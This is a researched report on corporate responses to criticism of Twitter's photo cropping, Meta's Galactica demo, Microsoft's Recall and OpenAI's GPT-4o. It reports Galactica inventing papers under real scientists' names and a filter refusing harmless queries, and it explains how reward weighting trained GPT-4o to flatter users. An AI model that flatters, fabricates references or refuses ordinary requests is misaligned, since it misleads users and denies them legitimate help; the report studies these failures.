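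The researchers defined equal treatment as demographic parity, meaning that the algorithm should focus on each group equally often. They measured gaps by dividing one group's rate by the other's. A ratio of 1 is perfect parity, and a ratio below 1 by more than a chosen tolerance counts as unequal treatment. In comparisons between a white person and a Black person, the algorithm focused on the white person about 54 percent of the time and on the Black person 46 percent, a ratio of 0.85. In comparisons between a man and a woman, it focused on the woman 58 percent of the time, although some users had complained that it favored men. Users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but the bias was far smaller than the viral examples implied.

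Prabhu and two colleagues found a larger racial gap when they copied the format of Arcieri's strips, using 500 pairs of standardised faces for each comparison. The table gives the percentage of pairs in each study in which the crop favoured the white person.

| Pair | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White woman, Black woman | 57 | 82 |
| White man, Black man | 52 | 59 |
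| White woman, Black man | 64 | 90 |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers arranged the pictures, so neither set of figures is the software's true bias. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately before comparing the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suggested that light skin stood out against the dark backgrounds common in the celebrity photos, but called this explanation speculative. Prabhu and colleagues warned that a small change, such as a different background shade, could radically alter the results, and that a company could use this to get whatever finding it wanted.

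The choice of photos mattered just as much for a second complaint, that the software cropped photos to women's bodies. In a random sample of tall photos, Yee and colleagues found that about 3 in 100 crops left out the head, for men and women alike, usually because the software had focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues instead chose 336 red-carpet photos of women in front of logo-covered backdrops, and 138 of the crops, or 41 percent, focused on the body. Both teams attributed such crops more to text and logos than to any tendency to focus on women's bodies. But a woman whose photo is cropped to her chest has the same reason to object, whatever the cause.

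### Leaving the crop to users

Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting the software until it favored no group would not be enough, because a crop's meaning depends on context that the software cannot understand. For example, cutting a Black man out of a photo of software engineers means something different from cutting him out of a photo of criminals. They also objected to the assumption that every photo has one best crop, and thought that the person posting a photo should decide how to present it.

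In *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), Twitter concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". It had already begun to act on this view. In March 2021 it tested showing photos of standard shapes in full on phones, and in May it released the change to everyone. Users could also preview how a photo would look before posting it. Li and colleagues wrote that Twitter had removed the algorithm altogether, but the company claimed only to have reduced its dependence on machine learning, and very long or wide photos were still cropped. Twitter's response therefore combined a partial rollback with documentation.

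The criticism very probably prompted this change. Twitter's promise came 13 days after Madland's thread, its stated reason matched what some users had asked for, and the accounts of the dispute mention no regulator or lawsuit. The change was also popular and easy to make. A spokesperson told VentureBeat (*Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*) that employees already knew people wanted more control over cropping, and Davis had tweeted within days that Twitter should stop cropping images. Twitter might eventually have made the same change without any complaint about race, though probably not so soon, and it would have had much less reason to publish a study.

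Removing a feature is not always the best remedy, even for a proven bias. Automatic cropping saved users effort and kept photos legible on small screens, and every alternative that Yee and colleagues considered had a drawback. Choosing the focus at random, in proportion to the scores, would give both faces a chance of being shown, but the same photo could look different each time. Asking users to mark a focal point would give them full control but annoy those who didn't care. Showing every photo whole might make very long ones too small to read.

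*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes repairing a harmful system from abandoning it, and notes that repair cannot satisfy critics who object to the system's existence. Abandoning automatic cropping suited Twitter because people could easily crop photos themselves. Abandonment would be a worse answer for a feature that users can't easily do without and whose errors could be reduced with better data or testing. Removal can also end outside scrutiny, as it did when Google blocked searches for gorillas. Twitter avoided that problem by publishing its code.

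### The bias bounty and the end of the team

Many technology companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. On 30 July 2021 Twitter opened what it billed as the industry's first bounty competition for algorithmic bias, inviting people to look for further harms in the cropping code. Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams ran the competition from Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. The prizes totaled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

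Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the $3,500 first prize by showing that altering a face to look slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned could raise its saliency score. Other entrants found that the software tended to crop out elderly and disabled people and was biased against Arabic writing, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. Twitter's own study had already reported a preference for white people, but it compared groups only by race and sex, so it missed the other biases. Users in 2020 had seen only finished crops, but the entrants had the code, so they could change one feature of a face and see how the score changed.

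The competition had little effect on the product, since most photos on Twitter's phone apps no longer went through the cropping software. It was also a more controlled form of criticism, since Twitter chose the system, set the rules and awarded the prizes. Shen and colleagues also warn that payment could weaken people's existing motivation to look for faults. Still, few companies had invited strangers to search for harms in their software, and Twitter kept publishing unflattering results. Later in 2021 it released a study showing that its timeline amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*.

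Sasha Costanza-Chock, who had criticised gender labels in image software, welcomed the opening of the cropping code but argued that companies also need internal teams to look for bias and harm (Berkman Klein Center, *Behind the scenes*, 2021). Twitter had such a team for only about another year. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in early November it laid off roughly half its staff, including Chowdhury and nearly all of the META team. Twitter kept showing photos uncropped, which didn't require specialists to keep checking the results, but it could no longer investigate new complaints in the same way.

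### Zoom's answer to the same thread

Madland's original complaint was about Zoom, which also replied quickly and invited him and his colleagues to discuss the problem with the engineers responsible for virtual backgrounds. This was a sensible way to diagnose a fault that might depend on the room and camera, but it moved the discussion out of public view. Nine months later Zoom's chief diversity officer, Damien Hooper-Campbell, told Reuters that "bias was not at play" and blamed the colleague's distance from the camera, headphones and seating position (Cyprus Mail, *Skin in the game*, 2021). Zoom published no study comparable to Twitter's, so outsiders could not check this explanation. The complaint appears to have led to no change, although Zoom may have improved its software without announcing it.

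The private call may have contributed to this outcome, since studies of many disputes have found that privately settled complaints less often lead to change. But Twitter's fault was also easier to demonstrate and to fix. Anyone could test a crop in seconds and post the result, while testing Zoom required a video call with someone the software failed to recognise. Removing virtual backgrounds would have affected everyone who used them to hide an untidy room, so Zoom would have had to make the software better at finding people's heads.

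Zoom's rivals did not clearly respond to Madland either. In June 2021 Google was preparing a feature for its own video service, Meet, that would brighten underexposed faces, and it presented this as a benefit for people with darker skin. But its product managers told Reuters that they had first noticed the problem well before the pandemic, and therefore before Madland's thread. Madland's colleague dealt with the fault himself by buying a green screen and better lighting.

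## Meta's Galactica science model

In November 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook, withdrew the public demo of its Galactica science model after about two days. Galactica was a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Scientists who tried it found that it produced convincing articles full of false statements, with references to papers that did not exist. Two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had the same weakness, and kept it online.

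### The model and the claims

About eight people from Papers with Code built Galactica. Meta had bought the website, which matches machine learning papers with their software, in 2019. Most language models of the time learned from text gathered across the web. Galactica learned from a smaller, selected collection, and 83 percent of it came from 48 million scientific papers, according to *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022). The largest version beat bigger general-purpose models on several technical tests. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored 20.4 percent, against 8.8 percent for Google's PaLM. That was a good result for 2022, though the model still got about four in five problems wrong.

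The team wanted to help scientists who had more papers than they could read. Search engines only point to documents, whereas a language model might answer a question directly or write a literature review. Taylor and colleagues believed that language models would be "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge". They acknowledged that such models can hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, and that there was a strong case for letting the models look things up. They left out this ability to see how far the model could get without it.

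Meta put a demo of Galactica online where anyone could type a title and receive an article. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, tweeted that the demo would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

### What scientists found

Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica about subjects he knew well. He wrote that every answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". When he asked about making 3D avatars of clothed people, Galactica made up a paper, along with a software page, under the name of Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* reported that Galactica attributed another invented paper to Thiemo Alldieck of Google. Black predicted that both men would be cited for work they had never done, and that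 other authors would then copy those citations.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of this kind of AI, found that 85 percent of an article about him was false. His *A Few Words About Bullshit* credits the writer David Chapman with one of the first examples, an article about bears in space.

Mathematicians ran their own tests in an online chat about Lean, a program that checks proofs. Van Doorn and Commelin (2022) posted some of the results. Galactica described the Liquid Tensor Experiment as a video game published by Ubisoft. It was a project, led by Commelin, to check a difficult modern theorem by computer. Galactica also wrote a statement in Lean that it presented as Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Galactica's version stated that if an odd prime *p* divides *aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ*, then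 *p* also divides *a*, *b* or *c*. This is false. If *p* is 3, *a* and *b* are 2 and *c* is 1, the expression equals 15, which 3 divides, but 3 does not divide 2 or 1. The notation and general look were right, so a reader would have had to do some mathematics to notice the mistake.

Galactica produced false references because it predicted each title from the preceding text, one piece at a time, as it did with everything else it wrote, rather than searching a database for a paper. Ross Taylor, who led the project, later blamed part of the problem on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he told Nathan Lambert that his team had raised the temperature for the demo because it improved the prose, but that this made the citations less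 accurate.

If the model picks the right word 90 percent of the time at each of ten points in a title, it will get the whole title right only about 35 percent of the time. A lower temperature would have helped with papers the model had learned well, but it could not have supplied a reference the model had never learned.

Some people objected that Galactica, which was meant to cover all of science, refused to answer some queries. The computer scientist Willie Agnew found that "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible*. Taylor said that the team had added a word filter to prevent offensive output, and that the filter also blocked harmless requests.

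### The complaint about presentation

Several critics were angrier about how Meta had described Galactica than about its errors, which are normal in a research demo. The biologist Carl Bergstrom complained that Galactica "pretends to be a portal to knowledge". Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, suggested not naming a model after the *Encyclopedia Galactica*, Isaac Asimov's fictional store of all human knowledge, unless people could trust the model. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica*, which collected these reactions, concluded that the overclaiming was worse than the mistakes.

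LeCun replied that people's quick trials did not reflect the tool's purpose. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, where LeCun also teaches, answered that if Meta did not want people to submit titles for encyclopedia articles, the home page should not invite them to. Davis was right, since many of the tests that circulated on Twitter used the demo as its home page suggested.

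Meta could have resolved this complaint quickly by rewriting the page and retracting LeCun's claim. No quick repair would have satisfied Black, because nobody knew how to stop a language model from inventing facts. The linguist Emily Bender argued that language models contain only information about how words are distributed in their training text, and so have no access to truth. Even a much more accurate model might not have answered this more basic objection.

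### Two days online

Meta released Galactica on Tuesday, 15 November 2022, and took the demo down early on Thursday, though many later accounts say the demo lasted three days. Papers with Code thanked the community for its feedback and wrote that it had "paused the demo for now". LeCun tweeted that it was no longer possible to "have some fun by casually misusing it", and added, "Happy?"

Meta never restored the demo, which had been the easiest way to use Galactica, but it left the paper and the unchanged models online. Anyone with the right equipment could still download and run the models. On her blog, AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane described questioning a public copy after the demo had closed. When she asked for the highest power reached by a room-temperature microwave laser, Galactica gave a figure about a billion times too high.

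Leaving the models available was probably sensible. Casual visitors to the website were the most likely to mistake a fluent article for a true one, and the least likely to download a large model. Researchers could still study the model's faults. Black later called the decision a good one because people then saw Galactica as a research prototype and no longer as a Meta product.

It is less clear whether the critics got what they wanted, because most of them described a danger without asking for a specific remedy. Black cautioned people about the hype, and Marcus warned of a flood of misinformation if nobody stopped the model.

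### The case for leaving it up

LeCun defended Galactica as a demo and a convenience, comparable to driver assistance in a car, and said scientists would still do the thinking. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports his argument that real articles would contain new and interesting science, even if written with Galactica's help. When the journalist Tristan Greene complained about the system, LeCun told him to read the Galactica paper's section on toxicity and bias (Greene, *Meta takes new AI system offline because Twitter users mean*, 2022).

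Meta had also attached a warning to every answer, stating that outputs "may be unreliable" and that language models are prone to hallucinate. Willison (2023) quotes Taylor as saying that the demo carried four such disclaimers and that the team had hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask. Taylor said journalists instead "queried it outside its domain".

That may be true of the jokes, but Black and the mathematicians asked about their own fields. Black also had a strong answer to the disclaimers. A warning on a website reaches only the people who use the site. Once someone pastes the text into a paper, later readers see a normal reference with a real scientist's name and no warning.

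LeCun's comparison with driver assistance works fairly well for an expert who checks each suggestion, since looking up a reference takes seconds. It works badly for people who are new to a subject, such as a student or a journalist, because they can't tell which sentences are false the way a driver can usually see when the car is leaving its lane.

Taylor has since conceded much of this and said that the team "should have known better." He said that it was overstretched, "lost situational awareness at launch" and released, without checks, a base model, which is trained only to continue text, not to respond to people.

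### Why Meta gave way so quickly

Meta had little to lose by withdrawing the demo. It was free, so Meta had no paying customers to compensate. It was also a separate website, and companies find stand-alone products easier to abandon than ones built into a larger service. Taylor recalled that language models were not a priority at Meta then. The team did lose an agreement to supply Galactica as a writing assistant to Overleaf, an online editor that many scientists use for their papers.

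The fact that Galactica was a free experiment can't fully explain why Meta withdrew it. BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta released in August 2022, was also free and experimental and also made offensive and untrue statements, but the company defended it and kept it running. Meta may have treated Galactica differently because the people calling it dangerous were researchers. Meta's AI laboratory hired scientists, published papers and relied on the respect of other researchers. A science model that attributes fake papers to real scientists damages the laboratory's standing with its peers, which is more serious than the embarrassment of a chatbot that insults strangers. This is an inference from the circumstances, and no one at Meta has confirmed it.

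Meta's reputation probably made the backlash worse. Taylor thought people still remembered the 2016 US election, after which Facebook had faced years of criticism over misinformation. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng sympathised with the researchers and praised the quick withdrawal, but noted that the public may hold big companies to a higher standard. Managers may also have worried about the law. Fast Company Middle East reported that Meta often resisted releasing such technology for fear of legal risk and public backlash, but the accounts of that week mention no regulator or lawsuit.

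The timing of Galactica's removal and Meta's own statement both suggest that the criticism caused it. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, also later said the company wanted to make sure that "people were not misled into using it", according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). But Taylor told Lambert that there was more to the story, which he was not sure he could discuss, and that the "true reasons" would astonish people. He may have meant an internal quarrel, or something unrelated to the scientists' complaints, so the cause is less certain than it otherwise appears.

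### ChatGPT, two weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 13 days after the Galactica demo closed. Like Galactica, ChatGPT gave fluent, confident answers that were sometimes false, and OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months.

LeCun has said that Galactica made things up less than ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT not particularly innovative*. Pineau said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. Both were defending their own company's work, and a proper comparison with ChatGPT would require asking both systems the same questions. Whichever was worse, ChatGPT also made up facts and stayed online, so inventing facts alone was not enough to force a language model offline in late 2022.

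Several differences could explain the two outcomes. OpenAI offered a general chatbot, which people could enjoy using for poems or recipes, while Meta had promised scientific papers, where one false reference is a serious fault. Taylor gave much of the credit to the chat format and doubted that a better model would have saved Galactica, given Meta's reputation at the time. LeCun said that established companies have more to lose than "cash-hungry startups". The number of users must have mattered too. If OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT after a few weeks, it would have annoyed millions of people and lost its lead, whereas Galactica had no time to acquire users who would miss it. The comparison can't show which difference was decisive, but the first suggests that Meta's own claims made the criticism much more damaging.

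### The effect on later releases

Meta became more cautious for a while. Fortune (2023) linked the reception of Galactica and BlenderBot to the company's near silence about putting generative AI into Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get it. LeCun said the form was required because "people threw vitriol at our face" the last time.

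Pineau, more calmly, told VentureBeat that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect and had released Galactica without a guide to responsible use, which it had since learned to provide. She also called it a "low-key release", which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's tweet. Someone leaked the restricted Llama model within about a week of its release, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

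LeCun and Black were still arguing about Galactica in 2024. LeCun told Black that his criticism had killed it, and Black replied that LeCun had killed it by overselling it, as Naik (2024) reported in *Who killed Galactica*. LeCun also pointed out that language models had since come into wide use without destroying scientific publishing. This is a fair reply to the direst warnings of 2022, but Black's narrower prediction has held up better, because invented references from other language models have since turned up in published papers.

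## Microsoft's Recall screenshot feature

Microsoft changed its Recall feature before most customers could use it, whereas Meta closed the Galactica demo after the public had tried it. Recall saved regular screenshots of a Windows PC so the owner could search them later. Soon after Microsoft announced it in May 2024, security researchers showed that thieves could steal this record far more easily than the company had said. Microsoft postponed the release, rebuilt Recall's security and released it in April 2025. The redesign answered most of the researchers' objections but did much less to protect people whose messages appear on someone else's screen.

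### What Microsoft announced

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft introduced Copilot+ PCs, Windows laptops with a chip for running AI models on the machine. Recall was their main selling point. Every few seconds it took a screenshot, which Microsoft called a snapshot, and AI software on the PC extracted the words. The software also converted words and pictures into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar when their subjects are related. Users could then find a web page about a red sofa by describing the sofa, without remembering the name of the shop. Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, compared Recall to a photographic memory in Axios' *Microsoft promises AI will give PCs total recall* (2024).

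Microsoft promised in *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* that snapshots would stay on the PC, and that owners could delete them, pause Recall or exclude particular apps and websites. It planned to release a preview to buyers on 18 June.

Privacy campaigners called Recall a potential "privacy nightmare", according to BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots*. Microsoft replied that Recall was an "optional experience" and that a hacker would have to get hold of the PC, unlock it and sign in before seeing any screenshots. But the company acknowledged in its FAQ, which the security researcher Kevin Beaumont quoted at the time, that Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers.

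### What Beaumont found

Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, obtained the unreleased software, got it running on a PC without the special chip and explored it for about a week. At the end of May he published *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, which reported that Recall copied the words from each screenshot into a plain-text database.

Microsoft had relied on disk encryption, which keeps a thief from reading the files on a laptop stolen while it is switched off. Once the owner signs in, however, Windows decrypts the files for any program the owner runs, including malware. An attacker could therefore use malware to copy the database remotely.

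Criminals already use programs called infostealers to collect saved passwords from infected computers. Beaumont tried a widely available one on his test machine. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the infostealer had taken his Recall data. Several days of text took up about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of it in seconds.

The table compares Microsoft's assurances with what Beaumont reported in his article and in Beaumont's social media posts.

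| Microsoft's assurance | Beaumont's finding |
|---|---|
| A hacker would need physical access to the PC | Malware could send the data to a distant thief |
| Only the owner could see the data | Another account on the same PC could open it |
| Recall was optional | It was on unless the owner turned it off |
| Owners could exclude websites | This worked in Microsoft's Edge browser but not in Google's Chrome |

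Recall would give malware on a PC months of history, already sorted by application, whereas the malware's own screenshots would show only what happens after it arrives. Some people objected that a PC with malware on it is lost anyway, which is partly true, since malware can take screenshots without Recall.

Recall also kept messages that the owner had deleted or that an app had set to disappear. It saved WhatsApp chats but not copy-protected films, so Windows could already keep some content out of the snapshots.

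Beaumont asked Microsoft to "recall Recall", rework it and release it later. He thought a genuinely optional version might suit a small group of users. He also asked for a review of the decisions that led to the first design.

### A demonstration that others could repeat

Beaumont's test was harder for Microsoft to dismiss than the campaigners' predictions of harm, which it could answer by repeating its assurances. The test contradicted a specific claim. If a company says that nobody can take the data without physical access, one remote theft proves it wrong. In the users' tests of Twitter's photo cropping, by contrast, a single picture could not establish bias.

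Some readers suspected that Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, had a grudge. His claims were also harder to check because he had held back technical details to give Microsoft time to act. In early June, another security researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published TotalRecall, a free tool that extracted and displayed Recall's data, which let anyone with a suitable test machine check the main finding. Other users running Recall in a preview version of Windows also found serious problems, according to Packet Storm's *Windows Recall Demands An Extraordinary Level Of Trust That Microsoft Hasnt Earned*.

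A public tool can help thieves as well as critics. In June 2024 this risk was small because almost nobody had Recall on a PC they used every day, and Microsoft could still change the design before anyone lost data. Publishing the same tool after the release would have been much harder to justify. But critics can test software this early only if they can get it, and companies often keep unreleased features on their own computers.

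Beaumont published first, Hagenah's tool followed within days, and Microsoft named neither of them when it announced its changes, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the two demonstrations. TechSpot credits Hagenah's tool with prompting the redesign, which is more than the evidence shows.

### Off by default, then postponed

Microsoft announced its first changes on 7 June, 18 days after introducing Recall and about a week after Beaumont's article. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) attributes them to customer feedback and a "clear signal" that the company could improve both the choice it gave people and the safeguards. This explanation is general, but the changes closely match the complaints.

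Recall would now be off unless the owner turned it on during setup. This answered Beaumont's objection that Microsoft was calling Recall optional when people had to opt out of it. Microsoft also said an employer's IT department could block snapshots but could not turn them on for an employee. The new default did not protect anyone whose partner or parent controlled the PC and turned Recall on. Privacy specialists had told Beaumont they were extremely worried about domestic abuse.

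Owners would also have to use Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove that they were present whenever they opened Recall. A colleague who sat down at an unlocked PC could no longer scroll through its Recall history without passing this check. But the check offers little protection from someone who knows the owner's PIN or can pressure the owner into signing in.

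The third change was to encrypt the search index, which had been a plain text database. Microsoft also said that Windows would decrypt snapshots only after the owner had signed in to Recall. Malware could no longer just copy a readable file. But Windows still had to decrypt the data to show it to the owner, and Microsoft had not yet explained how it would protect the data at that point.

In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, Willison called this "a very good call" and read it as a response to widespread criticism. Microsoft's announcement cited its Defender security software as a further protection but didn't mention that Defender had acted too late in Beaumont's test.

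On 13 June, five days before the planned release, Microsoft postponed Recall. It planned to release the feature first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows, so that they could help bring it up to the company's standards. The postponement met Beaumont's main request and gave the engineers time to do more than add a few safeguards to the original design.

### Regulators, Congress and the critics

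Two privacy regulators contacted Microsoft within days of the announcement. The UK Information Commissioner's Office asked what safeguards protected users, and Fortune (2024) reported that the Irish Data Protection Commission, the company's main privacy enforcer in the European Union, had also asked for information. Both can impose large fines, and the laws they enforce require companies to choose protective default settings. Their questions may well have contributed to Microsoft's decision to turn Recall off by default.

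Regulators' questions are a weaker explanation for the encryption. By 7 June, regulators had asked general questions and announced no findings, while Beaumont had described an unprotected database, which Microsoft then encrypted. The regulators' questions are also hard to separate entirely from public criticism, because people were already complaining about the product when regulators asked about it.

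Microsoft was also under pressure in the United States. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a 2023 breach of officials' email and called the company's security culture inadequate. In May the chief executive, Satya Nadella, emailed employees that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security". Beaumont quoted Nadella's email and wrote that Recall would show whether he was serious. Microsoft had also tied executives' pay to security goals, according to SATHEE, an Indian education site.

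The government review alone did not stop Recall. Microsoft announced the feature seven weeks after the review's report came out, and still planned to turn it on by default. The researchers provided proof, which the review could not, that a new product had the kind of weakness Microsoft had just promised to avoid.

The review may have mattered more for the postponement. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified to Congress about the company's security failures on 13 June, the day it delayed Recall. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pulls Back Wide Release of Criticized Windows AI Tool* (2024) discussed the decision in the context of the scrutiny of Microsoft's products, and the company cited its security programme as a reason. The hearing is a better explanation than Beaumont's article for why Microsoft went further than it had on 7 June. The company may also have found that the 11 days it had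 given itself on 7 June to finish and test new encryption were not enough.

The criticism therefore very probably caused the changes of 7 June, and it contributed to the delay, as did Congress and perhaps the engineering schedule. The delay was embarrassing because the new laptops went on sale without their best-known feature, but it did Microsoft fairly little harm because the company did not have to take the feature away from people who already relied on it.

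### The published design and the return

In its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture*, published on 27 September 2024, Microsoft said that Recall now kept and searched its data inside an enclave, a part of the computer's memory that even an administrator cannot read. A security chip protected the encryption keys, and the enclave released information only after the owner signed in. The new design answered the objection to the plain text database much more thoroughly than the June changes had, and should also have stopped other accounts on the PC from opening the data.

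Microsoft made other concessions. Owners could remove Recall from Windows completely, which met the objection of people who did not trust an off switch. A new filter, on by default, would help keep passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers out of the snapshots. In May the company had warned that Recall would not hide this information.

Microsoft also said that its own attack specialists had tested the design for months and that an outside security firm had reviewed it. The post did not include the firm's name or findings, so readers had to trust Microsoft's summary. The description of the design was more useful because researchers could compare it with the finished product.

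Microsoft missed an October release date, as Voss notes, and gave the new version to Insiders in November. PC Gamer's *Microsoft Recall finally launches for AI PC users* describes its release to ordinary customers in April 2025. That was ten months after the original date, though some later articles give the delay as a year or more. In the terms used for the earlier cases, this was a redesign with a documentation response, not a rollback, because Microsoft never dropped the screenshots.

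### Other people's messages

All of these protections are for the PC's owner. Suppose a woman sends a friend a message that disappears after a day. If the friend reads it on a computer with Recall switched on, a snapshot may keep the text for months. The friend can delete the snapshot or exclude the messaging app from Recall, but the woman may not know the copy exists.

The friend could always have taken screenshots by hand, so Recall did not create this risk, but it takes them automatically. People who would never deliberately save a private message may save hundreds without thinking about it. Better encryption makes the copies harder for outsiders to steal but does not stop Recall from making them.

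The makers of the messaging app Signal, the Brave browser and the ad and tracking blocker AdGuard introduced their own ways to stop Recall from capturing their users' screens, according to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*. Signal did so in May 2025 with the Windows protection designed for copyrighted films. Beaumont had found a year earlier that such films were missing from Recall's snapshots. Signal's method also blocks ordinary screenshots and can interfere with the screen readers that blind people use.

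Signal blocks Recall's screenshots of its chats by default on the recipient's computer, which protects senders who never chose to use Recall. But a recipient can turn the block off, and it doesn't protect messages sent through other apps. Developers who objected to Recall had found a way to block it without having to persuade Microsoft, though each had to build the block separately.

### Tests of the filter

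Microsoft claimed only that its filter would "help reduce" the amount of sensitive data in Recall, and in independent tests it missed some. In December 2024, the technology site Tom's Hardware tried the filter in the Insider version. Recall left out the card details on two online shops' payment pages but saved a card number typed into Notepad and a Social Security number in a loan application. The Register found in August 2025, after the general release, that Recall could still save some card numbers and passwords.

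These small tests by journalists show that the filter fails in ordinary situations, but not how often it fails in normal use. Software can recognise the labelled boxes on a payment page fairly easily, but people also keep passwords in notes and send account numbers in emails. A filter like this will probably always miss some of these, and users who assume it catches everything may be less careful about what they leave on the screen.

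### The second demonstration

In March 2026 Hagenah reported a new problem to Microsoft, which he demonstrated with a tool called TotalRecall Reloaded. The tool waits for the owner to sign in to Recall, then collects the information that Windows has decrypted and passed to a less protected program for display. It does not break into the enclave, which Hagenah described as "rock solid" in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*.

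iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour was within Recall's "current, documented security design". David Weston, a vice president for security, said the tool did not get past a security boundary and that time limits on each sign-in restricted what it could take.

Microsoft had a point, because it had said openly in its 2024 account that the display program was outside the enclave and was untrusted. Windows also generally lets the programs a person runs interact with one another, and changing this for Recall might require deep changes to the operating system. But Microsoft had also said in that account that the sign-in checks would restrict malware trying to "ride along" with the owner, which is almost exactly what Hagenah's tool did. According to Windows Central, the tool could keep collecting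 data long after the owner had stopped using Recall, and could get the most recent snapshots without any sign-in.

The two demonstrations had very different effects, so a repeatable test is not enough to make a company act. In 2024 the researchers had contradicted simple public assurances shortly before an important launch, while Congress was examining Microsoft's security. In 2026 the product was already on sale, the remaining weakness was harder to explain, and the company could point to a technical document that partly covered it. The effort required for a repair may also have mattered, since Microsoft had already made the easier improvements.

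### Recall in 2026

The changes have lasted. Recall is still available on supported PCs, and people still have to choose to turn it on. In January 2026, however, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft believed Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, possibly under another name. Microsoft has not confirmed this, and the sources gave no usage figures.

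Beaumont warned in 2024 that Recall could damage the whole Copilot brand. In September 2026 a Microsoft executive confirmed that the company no longer calls its new Surface computers Copilot+ PCs, although they keep the same features (Bowden, 2026, *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label*). Windows Central blamed the Recall dispute for tarnishing the name (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Is Microsoft Quietly Killing Off Its 'Copilot+ PC' Brand?*). Many Windows users had also complained about Copilot buttons in programs such as Notepad, so Recall was probably not the only reason for the change.

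In October 2026 journalists found that Microsoft was testing an app called Context Vault, which searches only the pages, files and screenshots that a person deliberately saves. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reports that the first reactions were still rather negative. Unlike Recall, the app would not automatically copy other people's messages, but the test version can use AI models in the cloud, whereas Recall processes data on the PC. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) found no evidence that the app will replace Recall, and Microsoft has not said whether it will release the app.

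## OpenAI's GPT-4o: a flattering update withdrawn and a retired model restored

OpenAI reversed two decisions about GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users complained in 2025. In April, users objected that an update had made the model absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August, the company replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5, then restored the old one for paying customers after users protested. Microsoft had redesigned Recall before many people depended on it, but ChatGPT already had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and some were attached to the warmth that others considered dangerous.

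### How a model learns to flatter

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to praise, agree with or reassure the user more than the facts justify. Researchers had described it years before the April update. Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat the answer a user seemed to prefer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites another test in which models dropped their first answer and adopted the user's answer 58 percent of the time.

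Training can encourage flattery even if nobody wants it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first trains a model on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

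The weight of each signal can decide what the model learns. In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 percent, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. A model could therefore become more sycophantic even though its trainers still reward accuracy.

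### The update of 25 April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company announced better memory and problem-solving, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds".

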